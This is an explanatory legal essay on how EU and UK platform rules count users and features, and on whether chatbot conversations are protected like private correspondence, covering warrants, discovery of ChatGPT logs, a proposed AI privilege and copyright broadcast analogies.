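WhatsApp is mainly used for private messages and calls, but since 2023 it has also had Channels, where a football club or a newspaper can post updates to anyone who follows it. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to WKZO. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission put WhatsApp in the top tier because of Channels and gave its owner, Meta, until mid-May to comply. The Commission called WhatsApp a "hybrid service" in *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) and confirmed that private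 messaging remained outside the definition of an online platform.

Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), email and private messaging fall outside the definition of a platform because they connect "a finite number of persons determined by the sender". Public groups and open channels can fall within it because the sender does not decide who will read the posts. A post in a group counts as public only if the software admits anyone who asks, without a person deciding whom to let in.

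Whether a message is public does not depend on how many people read it. A channel with a dozen followers is public, while a group of several hundred people whom an administrator approved one by one is private. The public part is separated from the private part first, and the user count under the Act then includes only users of the public part.

The Act applies to private messaging, although Stieffatre's *WhatsApp named 26th ‘Very Large Online Platform’ by DSA* describes it as exempt. The recitals class interpersonal communication services as "mere conduits", like internet access, so they owe the light duties of the bottom tier. Meta must now assess whether people use WhatsApp Channels to manipulate an election, but it has no such duty for private messages about the same election, and other EU rules protect the confidentiality of those messages.

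The EU has therefore put broadcast-style duties on a company while keeping its users' messages private within the same app. This was possible because Channels and messaging are separate features with separate audiences. A chatbot's mass audience consists of people having private exchanges, so a regulator cannot apply the duties to one feature and protect privacy in another. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT too, as a very large search engine.

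### Britain counts features as well as users

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also has a top category, but a service cannot enter it on user numbers alone. Under regulations from February 2025, a service belongs in Category 1 if it meets either of two tests:

- It has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, about half the population, and uses a system that recommends users' content to other users.
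- It has more than 7 million, about a tenth of the population, uses such a system, and also lets users forward or reshare each other's content.

The Act required ministers to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content spreads on a service, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, advised them that recommendation and resharing both speed up that spread. On a service with 20 million users, a recommendation feed and a share button, one false post can reach most users by evening, whereas very little spreads between users of an equally large site for looking up bus times. The British test is meant to measure how many people a single post could reach, which is closer to what worried broadcasting regulators than the EU's measure, the number of people who use a service.

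Category 1 services must, among other things, let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users, and protect journalism and content of democratic importance. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, went to court because it feared that the second test would cover the encyclopedia and that these duties would be a poor fit for its volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025, but the judge added that this did not permit Ofcom or the government to impose a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. A test based on features as well as user numbers is more precise, but a feature such as "recommends content" can describe an encyclopedia's editing tools as well as a video feed.

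Britain's Online Safety Act exempts ordinary email and text messages, but an app such as WhatsApp must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content even in private chats. Services that offer direct messages and have more than 3 million UK users fall into a separate category, 2B, and must publish transparency reports. Ofcom's codes of practice cannot recommend automated scanning of private messages, though the Act gives Ofcom a disputed power to order scanning for child abuse material.

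Ofcom must consider how many people can see content, what restricts access to it, and how easily users can forward it when deciding whether it is private or public. Under that test, a very large group could lose its private status even if an administrator approved every member. The British approach is a more realistic way to treat groups of a thousand people, but it makes it harder for someone to know before writing whether a message counts as private.

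### Limiting reach without reading messages

Forwarding worries lawmakers because it can give a private message the audience of a broadcast. In 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India and mobs killed people, the company reduced the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once to five in India and 20 elsewhere. It extended the limit of five to all countries in January 2019. In April 2020, WhatsApp began limiting users to one chat at a time when they forwarded a message that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

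A small change in the forwarding limit can matter because its effect multiplies with each round. Suppose that one person in every chat forwards a message once, to as many new chats as the app allows. The fifth round of forwarding would reach 3.2 million chats (20^5) with a limit of 20, but only 3,125 (5^5) with a limit of five. Real users forward less than this, and they can get around the limit by forwarding again or copying the text, so the actual difference is much smaller.

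WhatsApp reported that its first limits reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%, and that the 2020 rule reduced "highly forwarded" messages by 70%. These figures count all forwards, including useful ones, so they do not measure how much less misinformation people saw. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, studied the five-chat limit independently. They fed data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia into a model that epidemiologists use for infections. They found that the limit delayed the spread of content considerably but did not stop highly viral content from eventually spreading through the groups. Even so, the delay gives fact-checkers or the police time to respond.

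The forwarding limit is interesting as a template because it works without inspecting what messages say. The app counts how many times people have forwarded a message and applies the same limit to a recipe and a rumour. A forwarding limit would do little about a chatbot's mistakes, though, because users get them directly from the model, not from each other.

### Who counts as a user?

How well a user threshold works depends on how users are counted. Platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. The count includes anyone who posts something or is merely exposed to content on the platform, even without an account. Someone who glances at one product page counts the same as someone who spends three hours a day on TikTok.

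Companies count their own users, and the result can depend on the method. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million users who log in, barely above the threshold, and separately reports 132.5 million visits from people without logging in. For Pornhub, the Commission's list gives its own finding, "above 45", instead of a company figure.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, went to court over how to count a platform's users. It sells its own stock alongside that of outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part is an online platform, because Zalando's own listings are not information supplied by someone else. The company estimated the platform's audience at about 30 million, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. The European Commission counted everyone who visited the site, more than 83 million people.

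In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025). When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same dress, the site showed a single page for both, and shoppers learned who was selling it only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando's chief executive had complained to the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Pinsent Masons, that the Commission judged his company by its visitors and others by their users. The company appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

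WhatsApp avoided this outcome because it could separate the two audiences. According to Stieffatre, the Commission spent months checking the split between people who used Channels and people who only sent messages. The provider of a hybrid service must therefore be able to show who used which part, or the whole audience counts. An AI company whose model answers questions inside other firms' apps would find this rule hard to meet, since it may not know how many people use its model through those apps.

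Meta and TikTok have fought over counting for a different reason, the supervisory fee. The fee divides the Commission's costs among the largest services in proportion to their users, and the Act caps it at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income, as the European Commission (2023) noted when it drew up the fee rules. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has, and Meta objected that the others had to make up the difference. The Commission collected a modest €54.8 million at the end of 2025, according to its report on *The overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026).

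The Commission set the first fees using user estimates from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, rather than the companies' own numbers, as the General Court recounted in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025). On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on procedural grounds. It held that the counting method was so essential to the fee that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act rather than in an annex to each fee decision. A delegated act is a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court found no fault with the obligation to pay, and it let the fees stand for up to twelve months after the judgments become final.

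Tar and Newman (2025) observed in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings did not settle whether outside estimates are a fair way to count users. By March 2026 both judgments were under appeal and nine more fee cases were pending. The DSA also allows the Commission to set a common method for counting users towards the 45 million threshold, but in February 2026 Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that it had made this a lower priority. More than three years after the first designations, the EU still had no agreed way to count users for the rule it was enforcing.

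### The case against size thresholds

*Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) raises several difficulties with size-based rules, including how to count users. Eric Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University, and Jess Miers worked at Google at the time, though she wrote in a personal capacity. They were responding to American bills that would have weakened Section 230 only for large services. Section 230 is the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Florida's platform law of the same year used a threshold of 100 million monthly "participants" worldwide, a term they call incoherent. They generally think that a good rule should apply to companies of every size, and that lawmakers should drop a bad rule rather than apply it only to large companies.

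They find a flaw in each possible measure of size. Staff numbers understate the size of services that outsource moderation or leave it to volunteers. Market value depends on investors' guesses about future profits. User numbers don't show whether a service can afford the duties. Their example was Wikipedia, which had one of the world's biggest audiences but only about 250 employees and some $120 million a year in donations. The DSA later did what they had warned of and put Wikipedia in its top tier. Wikipedia reports 151.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than TikTok.

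A threshold also makes duties apply in full as soon as a service crosses it. A service nearing the threshold must build its compliance system early or break the law on the day it crosses, and if it builds early and growth stalls, the money is wasted. Goldman and Miers recommend averaging users over at least twelve months, allowing a phase-in period, and requiring a service to meet several measures at once before the duties apply. The DSA partly addresses the problem by averaging users over six months and giving companies four months to comply after designation.

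Companies may also split a service in two to stay below the user threshold, or sell it to a much larger company that already has a compliance department, which would reduce competition. Splitting makes little sense for a social network, because people join to be where everyone else is. It would be easier for an AI company, which could offer one model through several separately branded apps without making any of them less useful. A law could prevent this by counting the model's users, but they are harder to count than each app's users.

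They also predicted that thresholds would push services to collect more data about their users. The Zalando ruling creates that incentive, because a hybrid service can most reliably lower its official user count by tracking what each user views.

Much of their argument is about large services that lose their protection from liability, which leads to more lawsuits and to nervous moderators removing more lawful posts. That part does not carry over to Europe, because the DSA gives hosts of every size the same conditional protection and adds duties on top. Crossing 45 million users does not by itself make a company liable for a user's post.

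The best defence of tiers is that many compliance costs are fixed, which Goldman and Miers themselves list as a reason for having them. Suppose a risk assessment and an audit cost €1 million a year. That is two cents per user for a platform with 50 million users and €10 per user for one with 100,000. Applying the rule to everyone would hurt the smallest companies most and protect the incumbents. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted that the top-tier duties can be a significant cost even for a company of that size, but it dismissed Amazon's challenge.

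Fixed costs do not excuse a small service that does serious harm. When the British government set its thresholds, suicide prevention campaigners urged it to put small but dangerous sites in Category 1 because of their features alone. The government could have done so but declined. In April 2025 Ofcom opened an investigation into an online suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. Ofcom could investigate because the Act's basic duties on illegal content apply to services of any size. The forum had tens of thousands of members, and a user threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered a great many hobby sites.

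## What does the law protect in private messages, and are conversations with a chatbot covered?

Meta must assess the risks of WhatsApp Channels but not those of the private chats in the same app, because a much older body of law protects private messages from inspection. If that law also covers conversations with a chatbot, regulators will have trouble finding out what a model tells its users. If it does not, the police, the company that runs the chatbot and that company's opponents in court may all read what people typed believing nobody would.

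### What a sealed letter protects

In 1844 Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian revolutionary living in London, suspected that the British Post Office was opening his letters. He asked friends to put poppy seeds and grains of sand in their envelopes, and the envelopes arrived without them. The scandal that followed in Parliament extended beyond Mazzini's case, because anyone who writes to a distant friend has to trust a stranger to carry the letter. When the government runs the post, it can read the country's mail, and people who suspect it of doing so write less, or less honestly.

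In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the US Supreme Court required a warrant for opening sealed letters, but not for examining newspapers and pamphlets sent open to view. Orlando Jackson had mailed a lottery circular in a sealed envelope, and Congress had banned such circulars from the mail. The Court let his conviction stand because prosecutors could enforce the ban as long as they didn't open sealed letters without a warrant. They could, for instance, get evidence from the person who had received the letter.

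Jackson's defeat matters as much for AI as the rule about envelopes. Correspondence law stops the state and the carrier from opening letters, but it does not excuse people who write fraudulent or threatening ones. Congress had made mail fraud a crime in 1872, and that law covered sealed letters too.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). Someone had placed a dating advertisement online in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish confidentiality law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life, because the confidentiality of communications must sometimes give way to the prevention of crime.

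Telephone calls took longer to get the protection that letters had. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a wire outside a suspect's home was not a search, because nobody had entered the home or taken anything from it. The Court abandoned that view in *Katz* (1967), a case in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth to record a gambler's calls. Since then the usual test has been whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, even without a physical enclosure.

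### Carrier, keeper and correspondent

A carrier must not open a letter, but the recipient may do almost anything with it. If the recipient takes it to the police, the sender has no constitutional complaint. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an informer who wore a hidden radio transmitter while a suspect talked to him.

With email, a company stores copies of messages for years after delivery. American courts at first gave little protection to records that people left with companies. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) traces this "third-party doctrine" to a 1976 case about a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips and a 1979 case about the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled. In both, the Court in effect treated the company as a correspondent, reasoning that customers gave it the information voluntarily and took the risk that it would pass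 the information on.

Congress worried that the same reasoning would leave email unprotected, and in 1986 it passed the Stored Communications Act. The Act restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages may disclose the contents, and it specifies what the police need to demand them. For messages more than 180 days old, it allowed the police to use a subpoena, which does not require a judge to find probable cause.

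That was how investigators obtained about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, whose company sold a "male enhancement" pill. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) explains that the court also held the Act unconstitutional so far as it lets the government obtain the contents of those emails without a warrant. The court still upheld Warshak's fraud convictions because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

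The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the police had searched a robbery suspect when they obtained seven days of his phone's location records from a wireless company. Even Justice Anthony Kennedy, who dissented, thought the doctrine might not apply to the modern equivalents of a person's own papers, and he cited *Jackson* and *Warshak*.

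A chatbot company performs all three roles at once.

| Role | Older example | What the law usually allows | What the chatbot company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Post office, telephone company | Deliver the message, and look only as far as running the service requires | Takes the prompt to its servers and returns the answer |
| Keeper | Email or cloud storage company | Store the message, and give its contents to the police only with a warrant | Keeps the chat history |
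| Correspondent | The friend who receives the letter | Read it, keep it and show it to anyone, including the police | Its model processes the prompt and writes a reply |

Disputes about chat logs often depend on which role a court has in mind. American arguments about warrants concern the company's role as a keeper of messages, while the EU's confidentiality rules depend on whether it is a carrier of them. The proposed AI privilege, a legal rule that would keep some conversations with AI systems out of court, concerns the role of correspondent, since lawyers and doctors are correspondents with a duty of confidentiality.

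The company's model also writes half of the exchange. If an answer contains a libel or helps defraud the user, the privacy of the chat does not give the company a defence, just as the envelope did not give Jackson one. The user can still show the answer to a regulator or a journalist. Whether the company is legally the author is a separate question, which the user's privacy does not settle.

### Are prompts and answers protected contents?

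The Stored Communications Act protects the "contents" of "electronic communications". Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that typing to a machine is a communication in this sense, though this is not obvious. When someone visits a website, a browser and a server exchange data with no human at the other end, and courts have treated those transmissions as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about what counts as contents, but search queries and the information people type into online forms have qualified. A prompt is much like these, and the chatbot's answer reveals the substance of the exchange at least as well.

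Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law experts whom Pfefferkorn quotes, also conclude from the Act's legislative history that a prompt counts as contents, because the term does not require a second party to send or receive it. If they are right, the police need a warrant for prompts and answers, as they do for emails.

The government seems to agree, though the evidence for this is somewhat thin. When Homeland Security investigators applied for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, they cited the Act in their affidavit. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

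Two clauses in the Act could weaken the argument. For companies that store or process customers' data, the Act protects contents only if the provider has no authority to access them for any other purpose. A provider whose terms let it train new models on users' chats may have that authority, so a business account whose contract forbids training would have a stronger claim to protection. The Act also lets a provider disclose a message if the intended recipient consents. An email's recipient is someone other than the provider, but if the intended recipient of a prompt is the chatbot company, the company could consent on its own behalf, and the ban on voluntary disclosure would protect very little.

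*Warshak* would still offer protection if the statute did not, but it binds courts in only four states. In practice, much depends on what each company requires before it hands over data. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, while xAI's asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves room for disclosure without a warrant.

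### Working backwards from a prompt

In 2025, the government used the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT users' data to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts it already had. Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that an undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The prompts were innocent. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Forbes, which first reported the warrant. The government also asked OpenAI what else the user had discussed with ChatGPT and how they paid.

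OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet of data. Investigators have arrested a suspect, apparently because of personal details he let slip to the agent rather than anything in OpenAI's records.

This warrant was narrow, since it sought one account that had received particular long replies. With what Pfefferkorn calls a "reverse prompt warrant", police could instead seek everyone who had asked the chatbot a certain question. A company that can find one account from its text can presumably find many. Police already use similar warrants for search engines. If they demanded the identity of everyone who had looked up the address of a burned house, the results would include the arsonist, but also guests going to a party there and a driver delivering pizza.

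The number of such demands can grow quickly. In 2016, Google received its first "geofence" warrant, which covers every phone in an area at a certain time. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. OpenAI reported 71 government requests of all kinds for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the previous six months.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

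*Chatrie* arose from a May 2019 robbery in which a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to report every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google had this data from Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and that more than 500 million people had switched on. The police narrowed 19 anonymous users to nine and then to three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

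On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired this data, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records. The ruling applied even though the police had looked at only two hours of movements and a company held the records. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie may still lose.

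The opinion never mentions chatbots. But Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote it, compared Location History to "a personal journal" and grouped it with emails, documents and photographs that users reasonably see as their own even when they are on Google's servers. She also rejected the claim that users had shared their movements with Google in any normal sense. Google got the data because people were doing ordinary things with their phones.

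The government argued that Location History was optional, since only about a third of Google's account holders used it, and its lawyer said the case would be "much closer" if 80% did. The Supreme Court refused to make a constitutional right depend on a feature's popularity, and asked whether people would lose protection if the feature later became less popular. By that reasoning, someone who uses an obscure chatbot has the same claim to privacy as someone who uses ChatGPT. A company's reach may be a good reason to give it more duties, but it is a poor test of whether a user's conversation was private.

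*Chatrie* does not settle whether chat logs are protected from warrantless searches. Suarez and Mieczkowski, who write for practising lawyers, warn against relying on it alone because it is about location. They would combine its reasoning with *Warshak*, which is about content. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Google searches and complained that the majority had given no way to tell.

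State courts have already split on whether online searches are private. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Colorado's highest court had found such an expectation in 2023, under the state constitution.

A chat log resembles a journal more closely than a list of coordinates does, and people reread, rename and delete their chats. But Kagan described sharing as wanting a third party to see or use the information. Chatrie had no wish for Google to study his movements, while someone who types a question into a chatbot does want the company's system to use it. A court that regards the company as a correspondent could say that the user shared the prompt in the most ordinary sense. The better reply is probably that people also want an email service to filter their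 spam, and the *Warshak* court did not treat such automated processing as a reason to remove protection. Still, the question is closer than the enthusiasm for *Chatrie* suggests.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a reason that avoids this problem. He thought the data was Chatrie's property, one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment names, because the agreement with Google described it as the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. A person who gives a valet the keys still owns the car. Under OpenAI's terms, users own their prompts and the answers, so Gorsuch's approach might protect chats quite well, but no other justice joined his opinion.

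A warrant is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove expects the third-party doctrine to shrink until it rarely applies (TeachPrivacy, 2026). But he cites research in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review one. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, though the man can still object later to the use of particular items.

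### Twenty million conversations

The largest known disclosure of chats arose from a copyright lawsuit and did not involve the police. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. It later lifted the order for new chats, but Suarez and Mieczkowski point out that the publishers could still seek the logs OpenAI had already preserved.

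In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The next month, in *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a judge in the same court, cited Stein's order to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business.

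That is effectively the third-party doctrine, applied where the Fourth Amendment does not apply because the party asking is not the government. Parties to a lawsuit have to hand over relevant records, and OpenAI has both the prompts and the answers in every conversation it keeps. An email company can usually refuse a civil subpoena for its customers' messages because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil lawsuits. If Pfefferkorn is right that prompts and answers are protected contents, the Act should arguably bar disclosure of OpenAI's logs too, unless a court decides that OpenAI is a party to the conversations and can disclose its own correspondence.

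Removing names protects users only partly, because a person who describes a rare illness, a divorce and a small town in one conversation may still be easy to recognise. The court also restricted who could see the logs and what they could do with them, which probably protects users more than removing names does.

### Does European law require a person at the other end?

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life as well as correspondence, so it can apply even when only one party to a conversation is human. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), a Welsh college had monitored an employee's telephone calls, emails and internet use, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 covered all of them. A government may interfere only if the law allows it and it is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. Someone whose government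 collected their chatbot conversations would very probably have a case.

Article 8 binds states. The strictest rule for companies is in the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which requires member states, with some exceptions, to prohibit anyone but the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent. At first the directive mainly covered telephone and internet access companies. Since December 2020 it has also covered "interpersonal communications services" such as WhatsApp and Gmail, because the European Electronic Communications Code expanded the definition the directive relies on to include them.

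To be an interpersonal communications service, a service must meet these conditions:

1. Someone normally pays for it, and recitals to the Code accept personal data as a form of payment.
2. It enables a direct, interpersonal and interactive exchange of information.
3. The exchange is between a finite number of persons.
4. The people who start or join the exchange decide who receives it.
5. Communication is more than a minor feature of some other service, such as the chat window in a video game.

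A chatbot easily meets the requirements for payment and interactivity, and communication is not a minor feature of it. The words "interpersonal" and "between persons" are harder to satisfy because a model is not a person in EU law. However, OpenAI is a legal person, and under a recital, communications involving legal persons can count if a human being is involved "at least on one side". A lawyer for privacy campaigners could argue that every chat qualifies because it has a human on one side and a company on the other.

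The argument is clever but probably wrong. The recital makes sense for a customer who emails a shop through a third company's service. The definition describes a service that lets people reach others, and someone alone with ChatGPT is not reaching anyone. The same recital excludes ordinary websites and exchanges between machines. The European Commission's decision to designate ChatGPT as a search engine also fits better with seeing it as a source people consult than as a messaging service.

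The directive's protection depends on how a person reaches the model. A traveller who writes to an airline's AI assistant through WhatsApp is using an interpersonal communications service, so the directive protects the message from Meta in transit, though the airline can read it on arrival. If the traveller types the same words into the airline's own app, there is no separate carrier for the directive to restrain. ChatGPT added group chats in November 2025, and the messages that members of a group send each other look much more like interpersonal communication than a conversation with the model alone.

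For an ordinary chat, the main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers nearly any use of personal data. Unlike a rule of secrecy, it lets the company read and use a chat if it has a lawful basis, such as the user's consent or the company's own "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the user's. The company must say what it uses the data for, keep no more than it needs and delete it when the purpose ends. To use information about health, religion, politics or sex, which people often give chatbots, it needs explicit consent or another narrow exception. Users can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it erased.

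Regulators can enforce those duties. In March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Later that month Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the leak and the lack of a clear legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, with clearer notices and a way to object to training. Even so, the law limits what WhatsApp can do with a message to a friend more strictly than what a chatbot company can do with the same message. The GDPR also does not prevent a chat from being used in court.

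### Should there be an AI privilege?

Some people must keep what they are told confidential. A court generally cannot make a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence while seeking legal advice, and American federal courts give similar protection to conversations with a psychotherapist. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve users' chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed "something like 'AI privilege'". *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, by Roth and Wexler, quotes a post in which he wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

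The argument for a privilege covering users' chats is that people already use chatbots in place of professionals, often because they cannot afford one, and that they will be less candid if a prosecutor may read the transcript. OpenAI also had its own reasons to like the idea, since the privilege would have been very useful to it against the publishers.

An early American ruling on such a claim went the other way. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. On 17 February 2026 Rakoff, the judge in the case, explained why the prosecution could read them:

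- Claude is not a lawyer, and attorney-client privilege protects communications with one.
- The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner had not used Claude for the purpose of obtaining legal advice. Rakoff called this a closer question, since Heppner said he meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. Because they had not, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.
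- The separate "work product" rule, which protects preparation for a trial, did not apply either, because Heppner had made the documents on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Roth and Wexler, two law professors, think most of this is mistaken. Courts already extend attorney-client privilege to outsiders whose help is necessary for legal advice. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerned an accountant who worked for a law firm, and the judge said it would make no difference if a client brought along an interpreter instead of having the lawyer hire one. Roth and Wexler would apply the same test to a chatbot by asking whether the client needed it to get proper help from the lawyer. Someone who used it to organise a confused story before meeting an overworked public defender might pass, but someone who wanted a casual second opinion would not.

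They also dispute the point about confidentiality. A client must take reasonable steps to keep a secret, but is not legally expected to study the technical fine print of an online service. In *Chatrie*, decided four months after *Heppner*, the court was similarly impatient with the idea that users knowingly share whatever a company's terms allow it to collect. The tests differ, since *Chatrie* is about police searches and *Heppner* is about evidence, but Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy looks weaker now than it did in February.

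The wording of the work-product rules supports Roth and Wexler. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for" a party, and the criminal rule mentions documents "made by the defendant". In early 2026, federal judges in Michigan and Colorado protected the chatbot conversations of people who were representing themselves in civil cases. But the criminal rule limits what the prosecution can demand before trial, and the FBI had seized Heppner's documents with a warrant. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under their approach too.

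Neither side in that dispute needs a new privilege. Ira Robbins argues against creating one in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay Rakoff relied on. His main objection is that privileges protect relationships, and a relationship needs someone who owes a duty. Unlike a lawyer, a chatbot can't lose a licence for betraying a client, and its provider can rewrite the terms of service. A tool does not gain a privilege by doing a professional's work, just as an accountant's calculator has never had one. Robbins also sees no evidence that a privilege would lead people to confide more, and he expects litigants would pass awkward documents through a chatbot to hide them.

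Whether a privilege would mostly shield AI companies, as he warns, depends on how lawmakers write it. Attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can give it up. If an AI privilege belonged to the user in the same way, a family suing over a chatbot's advice could still show the conversation to a jury, and the company could not object. The privilege would be a bigger obstacle for litigants like the publishers, who needed millions of strangers' chats and had no practical way to ask them all for permission.

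The lack of a duty of confidence is a better objection to a privilege than to protecting chats at all, because legislators can create such a duty. Robbins proposes that they limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations, bar companies from training on them unless users opt in, and let judges decide when outsiders may see them. These rules would make the company a correspondent with a duty of confidence, while leaving the evidence available in serious cases. They would also help the great majority of users, who will never be in a lawsuit and have more reason to care how long the company keeps a chat than whether a jury could hear it.

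## Do millions of separate conversations with one AI system add up to a broadcast?

Even if a chatbot company owed every user a duty of confidence, its conversations would still all come from one source, and the law could treat them individually or together. Judges in copyright cases have faced a similar choice for decades. In the United States, the owner of a film controls its public performances but not its private ones, so companies that deliver films to one viewer at a time have often argued that each delivery is private.

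Maxwell's was a video shop where customers watched films in small private booths. They chose a film and shut the door, and an employee at the front of the shop played the tape to the television in their booth. In 1984, a federal appeals court held that these were public performances, partly because the shop played the same tape to one group of customers after another.

### A separate copy for every viewer

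Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, designed a video recorder that ran on its own servers. When a customer pressed "record", the servers made a copy of the programme for that customer alone, so ten thousand customers who recorded the same episode would have ten thousand copies. Film studios and television networks sued. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (2008), ruled that playing back those copies was not a public performance. The Copyright Act refers to the people "capable of receiving" a performance, and the judges took this to mean the potential audience of each transmission, which in Cablevision's case was a single subscriber.

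The trial judge had counted everyone who might watch the programme. The appeals judges objected that this would make every transmission public, since the potential audience of any film is the general public. They also rejected the studios' different theory, under which someone who recorded a programme in the den and sent it to a television in the bedroom could be performing it publicly. But they warned that a network could not generally escape copyright by giving each subscriber a separate copy.

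Aereo built a business very close to the one that warning described. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a television show, Aereo assigned one antenna to that person, saved a personal copy and streamed it a few seconds behind the live broadcast. Two subscribers who watched the same show used two antennas and two copies. Aereo had no licence from the broadcasters, but the Second Circuit, following its earlier decisions, let it keep operating.

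In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, 6–3. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that a company can transmit one performance through many separate transmissions. He compared this to an elected official, who can communicate "an idea, slogan, or speech" to constituents by phoning them individually or by speaking in a public square. Aereo's subscribers were "the public" because they were a large number of people who did not know each other.

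The statute had not changed between *Cablevision* and *Aereo*, and the engineering was similar. In *Aereo*, the Supreme Court looked at a programme's whole audience instead of the audience for each transmission. It also compared the businesses. To subscribers and broadcasters, Aereo was practically a cable company, and Congress had rewritten the Copyright Act in 1976 largely to bring cable companies under it. Cablevision already paid to carry its channels, and its customers were replaying programmes they could have watched live. The Court left remote recorders and cloud storage for another case, so *Cablevision* may still be right on its own facts.

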